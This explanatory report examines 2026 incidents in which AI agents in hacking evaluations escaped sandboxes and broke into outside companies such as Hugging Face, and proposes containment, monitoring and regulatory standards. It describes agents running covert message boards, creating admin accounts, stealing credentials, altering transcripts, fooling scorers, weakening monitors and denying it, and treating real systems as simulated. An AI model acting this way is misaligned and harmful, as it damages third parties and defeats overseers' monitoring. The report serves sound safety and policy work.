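Around May 26, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was using the message board in the package service and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report does not describe any follow-up action. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

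The failure was in the decision, since the monitoring had worked and the staff had understood much of what it showed. On July 5, another alert led staff to an administrator account and programs that agents had installed in the package service. OpenAI took the service offline that day, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The leaders of the response still did not know about the message board, although other staff had identified it more than a week earlier.

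The repairs blocked three requests to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on July 6, but just after midnight on July 8 agents found another way through. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI could have made the same repairs and restarted. A standard therefore also needs conditions for restarting. Staff should be able to explain what the agents did, and someone should have tested the repaired environment against an agent that already controls part of it.

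Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security tool flagged unusual activity connected with the package service, but nobody yet linked it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff made the link on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

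### How long did it take in other cases?

OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, and other developers often took much longer to learn what their agents had done.

| Case (2026) | When agents acted | Who noticed first | Delay before the developer or victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | June 26 | OpenAI's monitoring | About a day |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face | Two days at most for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |
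| Anthropic's first three disclosed incidents | From April | Anthropic, searching old records | Up to three or four months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, after its first search missed it | About seven months |
| Google's Gemini at Irregular | May | Irregular | Two to three months |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | Transluce | About three months |
| Epoch AI | October 20 | Epoch AI | Hours |

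In four of the seven cases, someone other than the developer noticed first. Developers cannot rely on outsiders to notice, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The table also leaves out undiscovered incidents, so typical delays may be longer than it shows.

### Monitoring that agents cannot alter

Live monitoring would have shortened most of these delays. OpenAI had some in July, but it had mainly monitored the chains of thought of coding agents its employees used, not those of models in research runs. It now aims to monitor every run in which a model has tools.

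Monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that transcripts agents had altered could show one command while a different one ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use other records. A standard should require a second record made outside the agent's machine, such as a log of its network traffic, and an alert whenever the two records disagree.

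METR argued in its *Updates* in October that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, the monitoring system should have its own administrators and credentials that no agent can reach. OpenAI's agents reached such credentials on July 19.

OpenAI is also putting sensors on the machines that run its agents and planting decoys. A decoy might be a password that no legitimate task needs. An agent that uses it has almost certainly exceeded its limits, so decoys should cause few false alarms. Newer models can make their written reasoning less informative to monitors, which is another reason to watch what agents do as well as what they write.

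### A named owner and a default of stopping

Each alert should go to a named person with the authority to stop the run, and that person's findings should reach whoever approves the next one. At OpenAI in early July, news of the message board did not reach whoever approved the next run. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents.

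OpenAI has also adopted a rule that its monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. The new rule would have required a pause by about 13:03, even if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read the company's stored secrets at 14:43 and took over the underlying machine at 15:59. A pause at 13:03 would probably have prevented both, if staff had treated the alert as serious.

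The rule would also have required a pause on June 27, since the staff knew the alert was genuine. But OpenAI only "expects" people to pause, and people under pressure to finish a test may find reasons not to. The company is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody responds. A standard should go further and require the run to end automatically unless somebody with authority records a decision to continue.

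### Would the new monitoring have caught the July attack?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible if the monitor had recognised the main board as a problem, because the first message appeared there about two and a half days before Hugging Face's servers disclosed their credentials.

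But the developer made this claim in retrospect, when it already knew what the attack looked like. OpenAI gives no test results to support it and does not report how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 20,000 agents and wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would receive 200 false alarms and need 100 hours to check them at half an hour each. They would soon ignore the alerts or spend most of their time pausing harmless runs. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, they would receive two false alarms.

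Outside testing gives a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR reported on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities. This does not disprove the claim, because the testers were deliberately looking for weaknesses, while the July agents made little effort to hide from people. The monitoring also caught, before they ran, the email-copying scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November. It may well catch agents as careless as those in July and still miss agents that try to avoid it.

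### Stop whole groups of agents

OpenAI took ten days to stop everything connected with the July attack. Staff began ending the ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked new ones by July 20. They reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the model itself. On July 29, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. It had received little traffic, which may be why they missed it.

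A standard should therefore require a current list of every running agent and the model behind it, and a control that stops agents by model, task or group. OpenAI is building tools to do this. The shutdown also has to cover what the agents leave behind. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages, and ended six programs agents had started. If they had stopped only the agents, anyone with the credentials could still have used the accounts.

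Developers should practise shutting agents down before one gets out. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach any system. The article argues that the drill should involve agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they can do together. It adds that the control has to cut off access even when an agent ignores the order, because an instruction to stop achieves little if the agent can keep using its tools.

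An outside inspector could test several of these requirements at once by simulating a breach among a group of agents in a sealed environment, without warning the staff on duty. The inspector would measure how long the staff took to notice the breach, decide what to do and stop the last agent, and how many of the accounts planted for the exercise they missed. The results would be much better evidence than a written response plan.

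### Preserve the evidence

On July 5, OpenAI rightly preserved the storage of the compromised package service before replacing it. The records from the main attack were less complete. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resetting an agent's container wiped its recent history. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

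OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, the day after agents had again gained administrator access to systems connected to it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they could not rule it out.

A standard should require developers to record each action with a time stamp and send the record straight to storage where agents cannot change or delete anything. Developers should also keep the records for longer than it takes to discover incidents. Given the delay in Anthropic's January case, a minimum of one year seems reasonable. Outsiders may need the records too. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

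### Tell the victims quickly

OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were likely involved on July 20, the day it found the link, and told the public on July 21. Almost all of the delay before then came from OpenAI not knowing about the link, so a rule requiring developers to disclose an incident within a day or two of confirming it would not have led to earlier disclosure in July.

The deadline should instead run from the first credible sign that an agent has reached an outside system. A one-day deadline looks feasible, given how quickly OpenAI acted once it had the evidence. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, but replacing a password unnecessarily is usually much less harmful than leaving a stolen one in use.

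A developer that knows an agent got out but not where it went should publish details that others can search for in their own logs, such as the network addresses the agent used. Hugging Face's investigation found the network name of OpenAI's package service, so a shared list of such names and a contact available at any hour might have revealed the link to OpenAI sooner.

The duty to notify should extend beyond the main victim. The owners of the exposed credentials that agents used in July also needed to know, as did the Modal customer whose application the agents took over. Legal duties to report incidents to governments are separate, because a report to a regulator does not by itself alert the companies that need to change their passwords.

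### Search past runs

When a new kind of incident comes to light anywhere in the industry, developers and evaluators should search their old records for it, because new monitoring won't detect past cases. One search may not be enough, since Anthropic's first search found only three of the four serious incidents it now knows about.

Evaluators should search too. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. That is mildly reassuring, but the case that Anthropic missed shows why evaluators should search again after an initial scan.

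A standard could make such results easier to judge by requiring developers to publish how many runs they searched and how. It could also require them to mix invented transcripts of break-ins into the real ones and report what share the search found. If the search missed a third of the invented break-ins, finding no real ones would be weak evidence that none had happened.

### Who should investigate?

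METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out what the agents did, whether they would have gone further under other conditions, and what in their training caused the behaviour. Investigators would also check whether the developer's planned fixes address those causes.

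The case for examining training is strong because a developer that knows only how its agents got out can repair the sandbox but cannot tell whether the next model will look for another way out. So far only OpenAI has examined its training records, and it has a stake in the findings.

METR made its proposal in late July. The August investigation that it carried out with Redwood Research fell well short of it.

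| What METR wants investigators to have | What the August investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of agents' activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
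| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The Institute for Security and Technology notes that METR said its review would be brief and would not comprehensively investigate root causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner.

Critics objected that OpenAI set the terms for examining the incident. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who examined it did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", as Common Dreams reported. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Other critics argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it and refuse to invite its authors back.

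The details partly support these objections. The thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning that OpenAI allowed were fewer than a third of those in the private report that Wijk and colleagues gave the company. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. At OpenAI's request, the seven agreed questions included whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a fair question, but a yes would shift some of the blame away from the model.

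METR worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and it also argues in its defence that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. Wijk and colleagues consider the investigation an excellent precedent. The agreement also gave them some protection against quiet censorship by letting them describe the scope and terms of their work.

This is a good defence of accepting OpenAI's terms in August, when the alternative may have been no outside account at all, but a weaker defence of using the same terms next time. METR depends on companies for access, though probably not for money, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August. As long as a company can refuse access, investigators have a reason to soften their reports.

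A standard could remove part of that pressure by setting the terms of an investigation before an incident happens. Developers would agree that investigators choose their own questions and can run the models involved. Redactions would cover only security details, personal data and genuine trade secrets, and a third party would settle disputes about them. OpenAI had restricted its research model so tightly that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a reasonable way to contain it, but the company could have kept a copy in a sealed environment for investigators.

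The terms should also cover the AI agents that help read the evidence. In August, these agents ran on one of the models under investigation. One of the investigators wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect the agents to sabotage the work, but that understanding such incidents looks likely to get harder. Bias or dishonesty in the agents would be easier to detect if investigators used models from at least two developers and had people check a random sample of the findings.

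## What does containment cost, and what can it not do?

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet, as everyone intended. But evaluators often have good reasons to give agents internet access, and removing it does not make the model behave better inside the sandbox.

### Does a sealed test measure the right thing?

A test in a sealed sandbox may understate what a model could do for a criminal, because the agent cannot download tools, read documentation or look up the target, all of which a human attacker can do. The developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. AISI left internet access on in July for much the same reason. It had accepted the risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires evaluators to justify internet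 access instead of granting it by default.

Evaluators can load most tools for hacking tests into the sandbox in advance, so this objection is weaker for those tests than it looks. It is stronger for tasks such as web research, which an agent can't do without pages to read. Internet access can also inflate a model's score, because the agent may find a published solution online instead of solving the problem itself. Evaluators can also choose an option between a sealed sandbox and the open internet.

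| Set-up | What it measures well | What it misses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Skill with tools loaded in advance | Finding and adapting new tools online | A forgotten connection or an unknown flaw |
| Recorded pages | Reading and using web documents | Logging in, posting, and anything newer than the recording | The service that supplies the pages may have connections of its own |
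| Simulated internet | How an agent treats outside systems and people | How it acts when it does not suspect a simulation | Agents may go looking for the real internet |
| Live access with consent | Behaviour on real systems | Results that others can repeat, since live sites change | Agents may act against people who never agreed |

Recorded pages are probably the best compromise for most research tasks. A simulated internet instead lets evaluators watch an agent deceive a maintainer or publish malicious code without real victims. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way before its release. Making the simulation convincing is difficult. In Anthropic's simulations, a language model plays the people the agent meets, and Anthropic admits that the agent may be able to tell from their messages. Trajectory Labs' agents recognised a copied website and went looking for the original.

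When a target's owner consents to live access, that consent doesn't cover anyone else the agent might reach. AISI's agents approached an open-source maintainer and other people who had nothing to do with the exercise. If the evaluator blocks every site whose owner has not agreed, the agent is left with a small network of real machines, which is much safer but no longer much like the internet. Anthropic decides on live access case by case, depending on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. That condition is reasonable if the monitor can block an action before it happens, but a monitor that reacts afterwards may let the first harmful message through.

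To measure how much a sealed test misses, evaluators could also run the same tasks both with no network and with recorded web pages. If the scores barely differ, live access would probably add little. If recorded pages raise scores a lot, evaluators have a reason to build a richer simulation before allowing a real connection.

### What the agent believes about its surroundings

A simulated test is informative only if the agent would behave similarly outside the simulation. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the runs where it did something severely harmful. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but treated the people as bots or actors.

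Simulated tests make models look more dangerous than they are if the models do harm only because they think nothing is real, but the tests are a fair warning if models adopt that belief because it lets them carry on. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found evidence in the original transcript that favours the second explanation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

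The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its malicious package. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded more to signs that it lacked permission than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% after researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. These replays began partway through a run, after the model had already chosen a course of action, so it may behave differently when given a clear prompt from the start.

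The harm from a misleading prompt is clearest when it hides a real connection, because the agent then has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The opposite lie, telling a sealed agent that it is on the live internet, would endanger nobody outside and might show how the agent acts when the stakes seem real. But a cautious agent might stop early, and the test would then not show how well it can hack. Developers who often mislead their models may also teach them to disbelieve true warnings. Anthropic suspects a related problem in its own models, which may already tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations.

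Telling an agent truthfully that everything around it is simulated also has drawbacks. The agent may do things it would not do to real people, or it may behave unusually well because it knows it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. The description also becomes false if a wrong network setting lets the agent reach real systems.

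Phrasing the boundary as an instruction, as Anthropic now asks evaluators to do, avoids that last problem, but the effect of an instruction may fade. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a single instruction at the start may not be enough.

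The agent also needs a working way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness prevented it. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's system.

### The evaluations and training that stopped

Strict containment can also delay work, and both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped a good deal of it after the July incidents.

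| Company | What it halted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All hacking evaluations, from July 23 | Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, and outside tests of unreleased models by August 31, after several weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks | Most had resumed by August 31, but some still needed a manual review or better monitoring |
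| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | A limited way to run code returned fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed the work case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on August 26 |

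OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new security work as bringing "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it did so in April, before it knew about any of its incidents.

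Most of these delays resulted from failed containment. If the sandboxes had held, neither company would have had the same reason to stop its tests. A security specialist makes a similar argument in SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*. Nobody knows what preventing the Hugging Face attack would have cost, the specialist writes, but a failure also takes up engineers' time and delays research.

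Good containment also has running costs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model runs being monitored, so a test that uses $50,000 of computing would need roughly another $10,000 for monitoring. Stricter environments can also delay safety research. On August 18, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra workloads were still waiting to move into the new environments. The company gave priority to safety and alignment work, but some of that work was presumably delayed too.

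### Could a small evaluator afford it?

Containment is easier for large developers to manage than for the organisations that check their work. NPR reports that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and they often have very little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, got four business days with Astra before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A one-day sandbox check would take up 5% of a 20-day evaluation but a quarter of a four-day one. Developers could therefore make containment much more manageable for evaluators by giving them access earlier.

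Some of the work, such as running escape trials, is cheap. The expensive part is probably finding people who can build a secure environment, check it before each test and respond to alerts at night. A university group with two researchers may not be able to do this.

Many tests don't need the strictest rules. If a model has no tools and only answers written biology questions, there is no agent to contain. Anthropic exempts customers who use released models with their safeguards on, which probably covers much of what universities do. But a standard should not exempt all such work, because Trajectory Labs says its agents had their built-in safeguards on when they attacked Epoch AI's website.

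If the cost drove small evaluators out, developers would lose specialists who think of tests their own staff would miss. The remaining evaluators would probably be those with the most money or the closest ties to developers. A shared test facility could spread the cost, but a developer would be a poor host because it could see and control the tests of its own models.

### What a sandbox leaves unchanged

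A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it does not change what the agent would try if the sandbox failed, whereas training can. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and gave one of them a few tasks that it could not legitimately complete, rewarding it on those tasks only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it much more usable, but now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the version Anthropic chose. Sealing the test environments would have prevented the break-ins but would not have changed this difference in reasoning.

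Containment also cannot protect the public from agents that have internet access by design, such as those that browse the web for a customer. The practices that US agencies published in October are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate models. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that these practices neglect the outsiders whom agents affect. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He is right about the gap, though his company has an interest in selling protection to such outsiders.

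The closest substitute for a sandbox is a check on each action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic tested Claude Code's checker on its own incidents and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The last figure may be low because that run looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise.

Verma (2026) raises a broader objection in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published in December by the Institute for Security and Technology. She argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. Anthropic's tests support her concern, since one monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Her claim is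 less convincing for containment than for control, because a barrier can hold an agent that nobody is watching, as OpenAI's outbound controls did for a while on July 9. But without monitoring, nobody would know how close the agent had come to getting through.

Defenders of containment can reply that it gives developers time to learn about a model. While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI did smaller training runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, an experiment that nobody could responsibly have run on real systems. That version attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did. This is useful evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks. But the extra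 time helps only if developers use it and if models behave in tests roughly as they would elsewhere.

### How far can anyone trust a sandbox?

AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox in July. This is weak evidence that the sandbox was strong, because the agents already had internet access and little reason to attack it.

Even a sandbox that holds today becomes less trustworthy as models get better at finding flaws and evaluators run more agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents find a new way out on average once in every 10,000 agent-days, where one agent-day is one agent running for one day. A test with 100 agents running for three days amounts to 300 agent-days. If escapes occur at random and agents do not help one another, the chance of at least one is:

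1 − e^(−300/10,000) ≈ 3%

If the next model finds flaws 100 times as fast, the chance of an escape in the same test rises to about 95%. With the older model, a test of 20,000 agent-days would have an 86% chance of an escape. A test of that size is realistic, since OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July. Running fewer agents for less time therefore also helps contain them.

A sandbox also has to let some information out, or nobody would learn anything from the test. The SC Media author's research team presented seven cases in which coding tools' sandboxes failed because of how the restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside the sandbox. A sealed network offers little protection if a person or program outside acts on harmful output from the agent.

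The clearest evidence that a sandbox is no longer enough would be a drill in which a model got through two independent layers within the budget of an ordinary test, using flaws nobody had planted. A developer should also stop relying on a component if agents find new flaws in it faster than engineers can fix them. OpenAI's package service had probably reached that point by July.

A drill in which the model does not escape is harder to interpret, because the model could have recognised the drill and held back. Anthropic expects that models may become able to do this. Evaluators could check by planting a flaw that the model should find easily, judging by its other work. If the model regularly finds such flaws in ordinary programming tasks but never in escape drills, its failure to escape is not evidence that the sandbox works.

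## Who could set and enforce a containment standard?

Unless someone can enforce a containment standard, developers and evaluators could adopt all of its measures and then drop them when a deadline approaches. As of December 2026, none of the main American AI laws requires anyone to contain a test. These laws require developers to publish policies and report certain incidents, and from 2028 Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an auditor.

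### What the current rules require

California passed its law first, and New York and Illinois followed it closely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places most of its duties on companies that train very large models and earn over $500 million a year. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must address models that get around oversight during internal use, so it could cover test environments, but the law doesn't require any particular protection.

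| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Tests before release | Outside evaluators | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers must evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models | Recommended | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers describe their own approach | Developers describe how they use them | Within 15 days |
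| California, SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Outside its main purpose | Creates a framework for independent assessments | Outside its main purpose |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers describe their own approach in detail | Developers describe how they use them | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Developers describe their own approach | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | Within 72 hours |
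| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Companies monitor models during training and deployment | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls | None among its four commitments |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets a broader duty, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and keep their models secure. A regulator could argue that a badly sealed test environment breaches this duty, but the article does not mention containment during tests. According to NPR, the Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators.

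The White House accord addresses the 2026 incidents most directly. Its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method.

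Evaluators fall outside most of these rules. Irregular, whose environments were involved in eight of the break-ins, did not sign the accord. The three state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, so an evaluator that trains none has no duties under them. Under these laws, giving a model to somebody mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can send an unreleased model to an evaluator before publishing the safety information that must accompany a release.

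### Would developers have had to report the 2026 incidents?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois define the term the same way. It covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm: death or injury from loss of control of a model, death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The published cases from 2026 include no deaths or injuries and no damage near $1 billion, so none seems to qualify on those grounds.

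In the fourth kind of incident, a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents altered some records and tried to fool the scorer. The exception might not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. In Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude broke into real companies, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal this, so the company probably had no duty to report it. The best fit is the October case in which two OpenAI agents weakened their monitoring during ordinary programming jobs and one of them denied it.

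Google learned at the end of July that Gemini had broken into three companies, and confirmed it on September 18. If a broader definition had counted any unauthorised entry into an outside system, a 72-hour rule would have required Google to inform a state government more than six weeks before it confirmed the break-ins. The public might still not have known, because all three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. SB 53 requires a yearly review of several definitions, but not of "critical safety incident".

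### How a voluntary standard could become binding

A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine under SB 53. If OpenAI promised in its framework to run every hacking test without outbound access, California's attorney general could sue over a test that had such access. Such a promise is probably the quickest way to make containment enforceable, because it needs no new law. But the fine cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about every 18 hours. Illinois allows up to $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

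The arrangement also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a company that promises "appropriate isolation" is harder to sue than one that promises a separate virtual machine for every run. A company can even weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York may do better. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If those rules can cover the content of frameworks, the office could ask every large developer how it contains its tests.

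Standards bodies could also strengthen these laws. In all three states, a framework must explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If NIST or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a containment standard, large developers would have to address it, though they could explain why they followed only part of it. For incident reports, California may accept a federal document with equally strict rules in place of its own, even if the document is voluntary. A developer that chooses to follow the document would then break state law by not complying with it.

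The accord's signatories have promised to meet and set standards themselves. They know their own systems best, but they have an interest in rules they already satisfy. Cooperation between competitors also carries legal risks, which Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) discuss in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks of Safety Pacts*. A shared rule about sandboxes should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow development, because it does not directly limit what the companies sell.

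Evaluators could add containment to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several of them have adopted. It already sets minimum working conditions and covers conflicts of interest.

Enforcers also have to find out about violations. SB 53 protects employees who manage these risks if they report a breach of the law to the attorney general. Staff at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so insiders may often be the first to know that a company has broken a promise. But the protection works by restricting developers, and may not help an evaluator's employees.

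### A list, a safety case or a certificate

A fixed list of controls is the easiest standard to check. An inspector with a list could have found the open connection at Irregular in minutes. But a list can cover only the dangers its writers thought of. A list written in June 2026 might have required sandboxes to have no direct internet connection. OpenAI's sandboxes met that condition in July, but the agents got out through the package service.

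A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a given run is safe. OpenAI proposed this approach on September 28. For a hacking test, the main claim might be that no agent can affect an outside system. The developer would have to show that the agent cannot reach outside systems through any service available to it, that a second barrier holds if the first one fails, and that staff can stop the run in time. A reviewer can challenge whichever step looks weakest. A safety case suits new kinds of test better than a list does, and it requires the developer to explain whether its barriers are independent.

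A safety case can also be persuasive and wrong. Anthropic reports that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection, so a safety case written in April would have stated in good faith that the environment was isolated. Only an actual connection test would have exposed the mistake. The developer also selects the evidence, and a reviewer with four days may not notice what is missing.

Under certification, an outside auditor makes the judgement, and Illinois has the most developed rules for such audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules address some of the objections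 to the August investigation at OpenAI, where the company controlled the terms.

An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework, so a developer that promises little about containment can still pass. The audit takes place only once a year, whereas agents at OpenAI got through the rebuilt package service within two days. The developer also chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the following year.

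Independent auditors may be hard to find. Accenture, a consulting firm, has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, but the two companies also work together to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. It is unclear whether Illinois would treat such a partnership as a financial interest. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered company staff during their careers.

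California has started to set up a system for auditing AI. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess models for compliance with state law, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. An auditor who checks only compliance with state law would have no containment rule to apply. But the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a second kind of audit, against an "advanced safety standard", and a containment standard could serve as one.

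| Form | 2026 failure it could have caught | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The open connection at Irregular | The agent uses a route that is not on the list |
| Safety case | The package service that several of OpenAI's barriers depended on | The argument rests on a false belief that nobody tested |
| Certification | A developer that ignores its own written rules | The environment changes after the audit, or the auditor is too close to the developer |

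A standard could combine all three. Every test would have to meet a short list of basic controls, and the riskiest tests would also need a safety case. Auditors could then, without advance notice, check random runs against the list and try to disprove the claims in the safety cases.

### What existing law can do after a break-in

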